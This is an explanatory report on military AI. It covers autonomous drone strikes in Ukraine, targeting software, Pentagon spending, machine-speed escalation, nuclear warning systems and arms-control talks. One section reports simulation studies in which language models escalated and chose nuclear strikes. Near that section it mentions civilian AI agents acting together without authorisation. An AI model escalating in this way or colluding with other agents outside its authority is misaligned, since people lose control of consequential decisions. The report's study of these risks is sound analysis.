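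Ukraine's defence ministry says that AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold this year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. In the ministry's trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. But AI-guided drones probably still make up a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, and McAuliffe cautions that nobody has reliable numbers.

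Sometimes a person chooses only the area to attack. In July Russian operators sent a drone towards part of Zaporizhzhia, and its software selected the exact point to strike. The drone killed three civilians at a petrol station.

Russia's V2U drone, in use since early 2025, leaves even fewer decisions to people. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found an Nvidia computer running software that can select targets. Versions from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication, so nobody could have guided or recalled them after launch. This is the best public evidence that an army has fielded a fully autonomous attack drone. However, the evidence comes from Russia's enemy, and while analysts can learn a drone's capabilities from its wreckage, they can rarely tell what its software selected in a particular attack.

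On 2 December 2026, Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones, 29 of them at Kyiv within five hours, according to UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). The city's mayor reported eight deaths, and the number of injured rose to 47. Kryzhanivska writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that the drones used an autonomous guidance system.

When Ukraine jams a Russian drone with target detection, the drone's response depends on its program, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky. Under the standard program it keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, and under another it strikes wherever it is. His explanation appears in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, the Ukrainian site vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report. On 3 December a drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in a residential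 district and killed at least four people, though it is not clear whether software selected the roof as the target.

Jamming was a cheap way to stop an attack already under way, but against the Russian drones attacking Kyiv it may only move the explosion to a different building. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare cannot bring these drones down or redirect them, and that Ukraine has to import every missile that works against them.

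Ukrainian specialists still expect drones to need human operators. One of them, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, points out that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own may go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. That supports Horowitz's argument that militaries want weapons they can control. But the argument is weaker for a drone over an enemy capital, where a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone on the side that launched it.

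### Claims that nobody has confirmed

Confirming an autonomous attack requires evidence that no person selected the target, that the weapon was in its autonomous mode at the time, and that it hit something. Most claims lack evidence for at least one of these points.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine had struck targets in Crimea with a drone that selected them without a link to a pilot. Ukraine does not mass-produce the drone, and the claim rests on the word of a government that benefits from looking advanced. Ukraine also reportedly used autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, but according to other reports it had programmed them in advance, in which case people may have chosen the targets. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes the "world's first" AI-controlled mission by a ground robot, but the system under test was for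 navigation, which does not require the robot to select targets.

The most famous claim concerns Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had "hunted down" Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel named the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which it described as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. News reports presented this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. But the panel did not show that any Kargu-2 had selected a person in that mode, or that one had killed anybody, and the manufacturer said that an operator must choose the target. The case shows that such a weapon may have been present on a battlefield in 2020. The V2U, five years more recent, is much better evidence of autonomous use.

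### Software that proposes targets

Targeting software has spread, and disputes about it are more about how people use it than whether it exists. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and the American Project Maven as deployed. Lavender reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this and said analysts examine each target independently.

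Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone footage, helped to narrow down targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg at the time that people checked the software's output. The US military has not published enough for outsiders to test that account.

Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. That is more than one a minute, but 50 analysts working 40-hour weeks could check them all, spending ten minutes on each. An army that gives each target 20 seconds has therefore chosen to do so, and could instead assign more analysts or work more slowly.

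To check a target, an operator also needs evidence that doesn't come from the software. Martyshchenko, in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes praise for software that sees a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square when the operator may not see it at all. An operator who approves the square without seeing the target is relying on the software for the fact they are supposed to confirm.

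### How smaller wars spread the technology

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026) offers the fullest account of how these systems travel. It covers every war in which great powers do not fight each other directly, so Ukraine counts although Russia is fighting there. The proposed mechanism is a chain:

1. Armies at war develop AI systems under pressure and improve them in combat.
2. The systems and the skill to use them spread to allies and armed groups.
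3. Great powers see what works and buy their own.
4. Their competition makes war between them more likely.

According to the paper, the evidence for faster development and spread is strong. Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last phase of flight, and the war has cut development cycles from years to months. Charles Ferguson gives a figure of weeks for Ukrainian products, but this probably reflects smaller changes, such as a software update or a different radio. Both timescales are far shorter than in peacetime procurement. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska warn that Russia has been sending jet drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

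Lessons from Ukraine spread through a network that did not exist before the war. By one estimate, four-fifths of the critical electronics in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers for a Russian factory that builds drones based on Iran's Shahed. Iran learns from how its designs perform in Ukraine, and it has passed later systems to Hezbollah and the Houthis in Yemen.

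American officials say these wars shaped their plans. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command as a response to recent advances in drone warfare and drew a lesson from Ukraine about the ability to adapt. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose for *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* that Iranian drones costing $100,000 had destroyed radars worth millions. Demand may also spread beyond the great powers. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, expects the boom in military AI investment to give smaller and middle powers a chance to catch up.

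The paper is less sure that any of this makes a great-power war more likely. It writes the probability of such a war as

P = E × R_crisis × R_escalation

where R_crisis is the usual rate of crises between great powers, R_escalation the share of crises that end in war, and E a multiplier for the effect of smaller wars. If E is 1, smaller wars make no difference. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one serious crisis occurs per decade and that one in 50 leads to war. The chance of war is then 2 percent per decade, and an E of 1.2 would raise it to 2.4 percent. The paper estimates only whether E is above 1, and makes no claim about how far.

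The paper gives three reasons why a military AI race could lead to war. AI might favour the attacker, which would reward striking first. It might leave leaders less time to decide. And past arms races were most dangerous between established rivals, which the United States and China are. But cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks in Ukraine extremely expensive, which suggests an advantage for defenders. Much of the new spending may be ordinary modernisation that would have happened anyway, and arms races do not reliably cause wars. The paper concludes that the effect on great-power war is plausible but possibly modest.

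The claim that military AI is spreading is better supported than the claim that its spread leads to war between great powers, and it matters more to whether the competition can be corrected. A capability is harder to withdraw once ten armies have it than when only two do, whether or not its spread ever leads to such a war.

### Armed groups and civil wars

Evidence on non-state groups shows drones spreading much faster than AI. Cartels in Mexico carried out only 5 drone attacks in 2020, but 107 the year after and 233 the year after that. In 2023 they passed that total by the end of June, with 260. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, although the attacks were already multiplying before those reports. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that such groups have so far acquired human skill rather than knowledge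 of AI.

Sudan's civil war looks similar. At least six outside states give the two sides material support. Both sides fly armed drones, and the army has reportedly used Iranian Mohajer-6s. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Mohajer-6, but its presence in Sudan is not evidence that software chooses targets there. The Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon are further along because their state supplier, Iran, is learning from the war in Ukraine. If Iran obtains Russian guidance software that works without a data link, they would probably be among the first armed groups to have it.

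### What the United States is trying to buy

In October 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions in the years to come (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). One programme already plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each.

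The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops uncrewed systems for all the services. It received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for 2027, almost 240 times as much. When officials launched the $1.5 trillion defence budget, they said it included the largest investment in drone warfare in American history (Pentagon, *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*).

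Scharre argued that there is no AI arms race partly because AI accounted for a small share of military spending, 0.7 percent in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and roughly 1 percent in the 2025 interview with Rodriguez. Whether that share is still small depends on what one counts and whose numbers one uses.

| What one counts | Amount | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
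| "Collaborative autonomy", 2027 request | $4.5 billion | 0.3% |
| The same plus purchases of uncrewed systems | $21.4 billion | 1.4% |
| The whole $53.6 billion request | $53.6 billion | 3.6% |
| The same plus government-owned AI infrastructure | $99.6 billion | 6.6% |
| Drone and counter-drone money in the Senate's 2027 bill | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

The $53.6 billion includes $14.4 billion for defending against drones and $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack, so not all of it is spending on AI weapons. But the $46 billion for computing infrastructure is plainly for AI. On any broad count, the Pentagon's planned spending exceeds Scharre's figure. If Congress granted the full 42 percent rise in the defence budget, growth in American spending would also pass Wallace's 10 percent threshold for an arms race, though Wallace requires a rival to pass it too.

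But Congress has not granted the $53.6 billion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that the administration put it in a separate $350 billion package that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. (Oliverio treats the roughly $50 billion that Hegseth requested in October as separate, but it may be the same money.) Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that in early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the package had probably reached a dead end and promised to look for "different vehicles". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion more for the autonomous warfare group. That sum excludes other AI spending, so AI's share of the budget is higher than 0.6 percent, and Scharre's estimate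 of about 1 percent may still describe what Congress is willing to fund.

### China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia publishes figures that would allow the same calculation, so outsiders have to judge their programmes by what they display, sell or lose in battle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list three Chinese systems: an aircraft that carries a swarm of drones, an uncrewed patrol ship, and ChatBIT, a language model for command work. China has not fought a major war in which it could test them. Its largest known contribution to fielded military AI may be the parts it sells to Russia.

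Russia began developing its autonomous guidance systems in 2023, according to Kryzhanivska. The V2U was in use by early 2025, and in December 2026, about three years after development began, Russia sent jet drones with autonomous guidance against Kyiv. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in the new Geran-5, so Russia still depends on imported parts and can get them despite sanctions.

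### Faster models and slower armies

The AI models that militaries could draw on are improving even faster. The evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research.

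Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without the developer's permission, match the leading companies' advances within months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, and the best American one about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cyber operations. A developer that restricts a dangerous hacking model to approved customers can therefore expect others to have an equally capable one in about half a year, unless the makers of open models hold back too.

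None of this turns directly into weapons. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and an enemy works hard to keep battlefield tasks from being well specified. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A drone's computer must also be small, light and able to run on the drone's own battery, so a better model in a data centre may not improve the drone. Someone must then build the weapon in quantity and teach soldiers to use it.

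Faster AI research helps an army most when it has already cut the delays in these later steps, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a peacetime military needs 12 months to get a better model, 12 to adapt it to a weapon, 24 to buy the weapon and 12 to train units, for a total of 60. If model progress doubles in speed, the first step takes 6 months and the total falls to 54, a saving of 10 percent. Now suppose a unit at war needs 3 months for the model and 1 for each of the other steps, for a total of 6. The same doubling cuts the total to 4.5 months, a saving of 25 percent.

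The American military still faces obstacles to fielding autonomous weapons. Replicator, a programme that the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones, ran into unreliable hardware and supply shortages, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the forces have been slow to work the lessons of recent wars into training and doctrine. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier package of one-time defence money almost a year after Congress approved it. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work in October 2027, but needs legislation first.

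These delays leave time for correction in the United States, as one would expect from Scharre's argument about adoption. There is much less time in Ukraine and Russia, where the systems are in use.

### What could still be withdrawn

Withdrawing a capability requires somebody who controls it and is willing to pay for giving it up. The entries below are judgements.

| Capability | Who could withdraw it | Main cost |
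|---|---|---|
| Targeting software such as Maven or Lavender | The military that runs it | More analysts, or fewer targets |
| Target selection on Russian drones | Russia; China could slow production by withholding parts | Russia would lose more drones to jamming; China would lose sales and strain a partnership |
| Final guidance on Ukrainian drones | Ukraine | More misses while under attack |
| American drone forces not yet built | Congress | A possible disadvantage in a later war |
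| Closed AI models in military use | The developer or its government | Lost revenue and a gap in the systems that rely on them |
| Open-weight models and drone-building skill | Nobody | None available at any price |

Targeting software is the easiest of the deployed systems to withdraw, because it runs on computers that one military controls and analysts found targets before it existed. Without it, a military would find fewer targets, and it would need far more people to match the pace that Israeli forces reportedly reached in Gaza. A military could also keep the software and spend longer reviewing the targets, which would slow it down less than giving the software up.

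Drone guidance software is just as easy to delete, but much harder for an army to give up. If it raises a drone's chance of hitting from 10 to 40 percent, an army without it must launch four times as many drones to get the same number of hits, and expose its pilots to return fire more often. Ukraine will not accept that while Russia keeps its own software, and Russia has shown no sign of wanting a mutual limit. After a ceasefire, both sides would lose little by storing the drones, but the engineers would still know how to build them.

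Outsiders could restrict the supply of drone parts. If China does supply four-fifths of the critical electronics in Russian drones, cutting off that supply could slow Russian production more than any treaty now under discussion. But ordinary electronics have many civilian buyers and are easy to resell, as the 93 foreign components in the Geran-5 suggest. A cut-off would probably make the drones scarcer and more expensive for a time without ending production.

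A weapons programme is easiest to stop before an army has built its forces around the weapon, and the United States has not yet done so with mass drones. Congress can still refuse the money or attach conditions to it, without inspectors or a rival's consent. But a refusal might not stop the programme. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the Pentagon would then consider giving up some costlier conventional weapons to keep funding drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. If it did, American forces would depend more heavily on drones, and a later Congress would find them harder to withdraw.

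## Whether automated systems can outrun human intervention

Congress can take years to change which systems American forces deploy, but an officer trying to stop a clash between two groups of drones might have less than a minute. Whether the officer can act in time depends on how quickly each side's machines react to the other's, and on whether their reactions get stronger or weaker as the clash goes on.

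### How two machines could escalate

Picture two rival navies that patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. A clash could develop in four stages:

1. **Sensing.** A boat from country A turns towards a boat from country B and switches on its radar.
2. **Classification.** Software on B's boat matches the radar signal to a known pattern and labels it as preparation to fire.
3. **Response.** B's boat jams the radar, because its rules prescribe jamming for that label.
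4. **The other side's reading.** A's boat loses its radar picture and its link to shore. Its software labels this as an attack, and its rules allow it to fire.

B's boat now detects gunfire, and the stages repeat with the roles reversed. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the problem arises only when the two sets of rules interact. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls cases like this inadvertent escalation, where a state acts deliberately but does not expect its rival to escalate in response (2025). Accidental escalation, by contrast, starts with a mistaken or unauthorised act.

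Crewed boats could go through the same stages, but a sailor could radio the other boat or hold fire for a minute to see what it did next. Without a crew, somebody on shore has to notice the clash and stop it.

In a hypothetical clash, each side answers the other in 2 seconds, and a person needs 90 seconds to understand the clash and halt it. By then there would have been 45 responses. If both systems stopped after every fifth response to wait for a person, there would have been only 5. The pause would begin after 10 seconds, leaving the person the remaining 80 seconds to work out what is happening.

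The pause has to last until the officer is ready. If the boats resumed automatically after 5 seconds, each block of five responses would take 15 seconds, and 30 responses would fit into the minute and a half. Faster officers would not help much either, because without a pause, one who needed only 45 seconds would still be too late to prevent the first 22 responses.

A clash of forty-five responses fades out if each response is 10 percent weaker than the one before, since the last is then less than 1 percent as strong as the first. If each is 10 percent stronger, the fifth is only about one and a half times as strong as the first, but the last is about 66 times as strong. Navies could therefore also prevent a runaway clash by programming their boats to respond with less force than they receive, but a rival who learned of the rule could harass those boats, knowing the response would be weaker.

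### The flash crash of 2010

The best-measured example of automated systems outrunning people comes from finance, because exchanges record the time of every trade. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade that day in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

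At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

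By 2:45:28 buyers' waiting orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the contract was almost back to its price before the drop. SEC (2010) slides from later that month date the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing doesn't prove that the pause alone caused the rebound, since low prices also attract buyers.

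A person can't understand a market crash in five seconds, but the exchange's safeguard didn't require anyone to. It checked only whether the next trades would push the price outside a set range. During the five-second pause, traders and their programs could change or cancel orders, and trading restarted with an auction. Regulators published their explanation almost five months later. In terms of the correction loop, the exchange carried out a remedy without waiting for anyone to trace the cause.

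Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-speed traders' programs behaved much as they had on the three previous days. As with the boats in the strait, the crash did not require a malfunction. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

War is harder to correct than a market crash for two reasons. First, the exchange could halt all trading in the E-mini, but no one has the authority to halt two navies. Even the pause on 6 May covered only one contract, and some individual shares kept falling. Second, a missile strike can't be reversed, whereas the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

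### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and can recommend a launch or carry one out. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-seeking missile. The system received no friendly identification signal from the jet. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen.

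A day later, an American F-16 pilot saw a warning that a radar had locked on to the plane, assumed the radar was an enemy's, and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery on the pilot's own side. Nobody was hurt, but the same kind of mistake occurs in the fourth stage of the sequence in the strait, when one side misreads what the other side's machine is doing.

On 2 April another battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, the crew received an order to ready the launchers, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

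A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. It also pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the war, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. At that rate of flying, an error once in every 20,000 flights would mean two friendly aircraft shot down.

These incidents show that automation can defeat human control even when a person is formally in charge. They don't show a runaway clash, because each ended after a single launch. The ten days between the two shootdowns also show that correction can be slow even when the harm is obvious.

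### When approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. In the experiment Horowitz cites, people with a computer aid in a simulated flight task missed about 41 percent of the events the aid failed to flag, while people without the aid missed about 3 percent.

SIPRI gives two reasons why human oversight of software could get worse in armed forces. A recommendation is harder to challenge when nobody can see how the software arrived at it. Even users who fully understand the software may lack the time to check its output, or have too much data to go through.

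A careful reviewer can also come under pressure to be less careful. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. The reviewer catches 7 of the wrong ones but also rejects 5 percent of the correct ones, or about 50. This cuts wrongful strikes from 10 to 3. But about seven in eight of the rejections are mistakes, and a commander who looks only at that record will see someone who keeps letting real targets go. As the software improves, the record looks worse because there are fewer errors to catch.

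Armed forces could measure how reliable a reviewer's approval is. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to some luggage scans and record whether screeners notice them. A targeting unit could likewise add known errors to its review queue and slow the work down when reviewers miss too many. SIPRI recommends setting training standards for users and having them check information against several sources and systems. These measures take time, so they suit a list of targets for the next day much better than an object on radar that is a minute away.

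### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested what happens when AI models make the decisions themselves. In each run, eight copies of a model each led an invented country for 14 turns, each representing a day, and chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models through three scenarios, ten times each.

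All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 turns. In the scenario that began peacefully, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 chose none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time. Rivera and colleagues called their results a proof of concept, and developers have since replaced all five models.

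*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each leader announced an intention and chose an action, and the action did not have to match the intention. Both leaders did this before seeing what the other had done.

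In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

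Three times a model's move resulted in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. The rule gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 percent chance of being stronger than the leader intended. The opponent saw only the stronger action and could not tell that it was an accident.

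The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Concessions were therefore a poor way to win. Payne also didn't test human players in the same game, so the results can't show that people would have been more restrained.

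*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose actual use less than 2 percent of the time.

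The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Payne counted games in which nuclear weapons were used at least once, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. The rest of the difference may come from the scoring and from how each side's moves provoked the other, which a single question leaves out.

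For a staff officer who consults a model, its inconsistency may be a bigger problem than its average answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may partly reflect what those states would do. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

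None of these experiments tests speed. The simulations wait for every model to answer before the next turn begins, so no side can lose by being slow. They also leave out the people who would normally read a model's advice and could reject it. The experiments test general language models, while the weapons now in use mostly run narrow software that labels radar signals or images. Unlike GPT-5.2, such software would not become more aggressive because of a deadline, though it can still mistake a jet for a missile.

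The results are better evidence of the advice that headquarters might get than of what drones would do to each other. But better results would not have been fully reassuring either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically once a military uses it. METR reported in August 2026 that civilian AI agents outside the laboratory had acted together without authorisation that July.

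### Nuclear warning and nuclear launch

An AI system in a nuclear force could only analyse information, for instance by searching satellite data for signs of a missile launch, or it could have the authority to order a launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These statements concern the decision itself, so they still allow a great deal of automated analysis. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, states also have not agreed on what human control means in practice.

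In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear state would keep humans in charge of launch decisions. Like Horowitz, they think automation might appeal to weaker states. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent, though by most accounts it would have left the launch decision to officers.

Automated analysis can influence a launch decision even if people make it. Suppose a warning system detects almost every real attack and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, while a real attack comes once in 100 years. Fewer than 3 percent of its alarms are real, so an officer who doubts them, as Petrov did, will nearly always be right. If better software cuts false alarms to one in 100,000 days, about 73 percent of alarms are real. False alarms are then a hundred times rarer, but officers have much less reason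 to doubt one when it occurs, and more than a quarter of all alarms are still false.

In a crisis, leaders need to know where a missile will land and what an enemy leader intends. SIPRI expects AI to do well at predicting the landing point, which depends on physics, but badly at predicting intent.

How much time leaders have to question an automated system's analysis depends on their nuclear forces. Russia and the United States keep some of their weapons ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to act on a false alarm. Some states let one leader order a strike, while others may need a collective decision. SIPRI suggests requiring several people to give approval at critical points, which would add time and give someone a chance to object.

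Conventional forces could set off a nuclear alarm too, even without AI in the nuclear force itself, because they share equipment with nuclear ones. The US satellites that watch for nuclear attacks also detect conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A cyberattack meant to blind an enemy's conventional defences could look like the first move in a nuclear strike. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerial attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

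### Where tight coupling exists today

The public evidence supports the following judgements about where one system's action triggers another's response before a person could realistically step in.

| Setting | What triggers what | Does tight coupling exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Software detects a missile and fires at it | Yes, but the missile usually cannot respond |
| Jamming of attack drones | The drone loses its signal and changes its behaviour | Yes, usually for a single step |
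| Cyber operations | Automated attacks trigger automated defences | In places, but there is little evidence of long exchanges between states |
| Rival drone fleets | Each fleet reacts to the other's moves | Feared, with no confirmed case |
| AI advice to leaders | A model recommends escalation and a leader follows it | Feared, since a person still has to act on the advice |
| Nuclear launch | A warning leads to a launch | People decide, but may have only minutes |

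The drones over Ukraine are the closest parallel to the boats in the strait. Jamming can make a Russian drone strike wherever it is, without an operator's approval. But the drone destroys itself when it strikes, so the sequence would continue only if the strike automatically triggered a Ukrainian response, and that response triggered another Russian one. The same sequence would be more dangerous between two countries at peace because it could start a war, whereas Russia and Ukraine are already fighting one.

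The United States and China, whose forces are most likely to meet in that way, have not yet built large autonomous fleets, as far as outsiders can tell. If Scharre is right that battles between swarms along a whole front are decades away, governments have time to agree on pauses before they need them. But armed forces don't publish their software's response times or the rules it follows, so the lack of a confirmed runaway clash is only weak evidence that existing systems could not produce one.

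AI advice to leaders is harder to judge, because the facts are changing quickly. In November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most consequential defence needs, because it lacked computing infrastructure and procurement was slow. Two months later the Pentagon set a 30-day deadline for supplying new commercial models, which should have eased access, but giving officers access to a model is still far from having a president follow its advice within minutes.

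Of the military decisions that risk the worst possible outcome, launching nuclear weapons on warning allows the least time, and that deadline is decades older than modern AI. The United States and Russia could give their leaders more time by taking some missiles off high alert, whatever they decide about software.

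## Whether binding restrictions still work

A legally binding rule may not change what states do. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for two decades, while governments have kept some promises that no court could enforce. In practice, a restriction on military AI binds only if states obey it when breaking it would give them an advantage. States may go unconstrained because there is no rule, or because they ignore the rule, waive it or never find it inconvenient. No public case clearly shows a rule making a state give up a military AI capability it found useful.

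### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its members decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, and held them in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which cannot make law and carries out tasks that the members set. The wording of those tasks shows how far the talks have come. The entries for 2021 and 2023 paraphrase the official texts in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025).

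| Decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the questions that the technology raises |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument, and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding |

An instrument is a text that states can adopt as a treaty or as guidelines. The change from "measures" to "an instrument" is progress because the experts now have to produce a single document. But members had already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, so they conceded nothing by repeating it.

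Procedure explains much of the delay. At the 2021 review conference, most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The experts got ten days of meetings for the following year. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused in November 2024 to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, which forced delegates to meet informally. The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

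The experts met formally on 30 days between 2024 and 2026, less than 3 percent of the days in that period, though they also consulted informally. Governments could therefore make the deciding step of the correction loop much shorter by meeting more often, provided they wanted an agreement.

### What the experts agreed, and what they cut

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their elements by consensus, so Russia and the United States both accepted them. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats the following week. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that the law of war applies. It calls for human control and judgment to ensure that attacks comply with that law, and lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The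 American delegate singled out the description for praise because the group had failed for years to agree on one.

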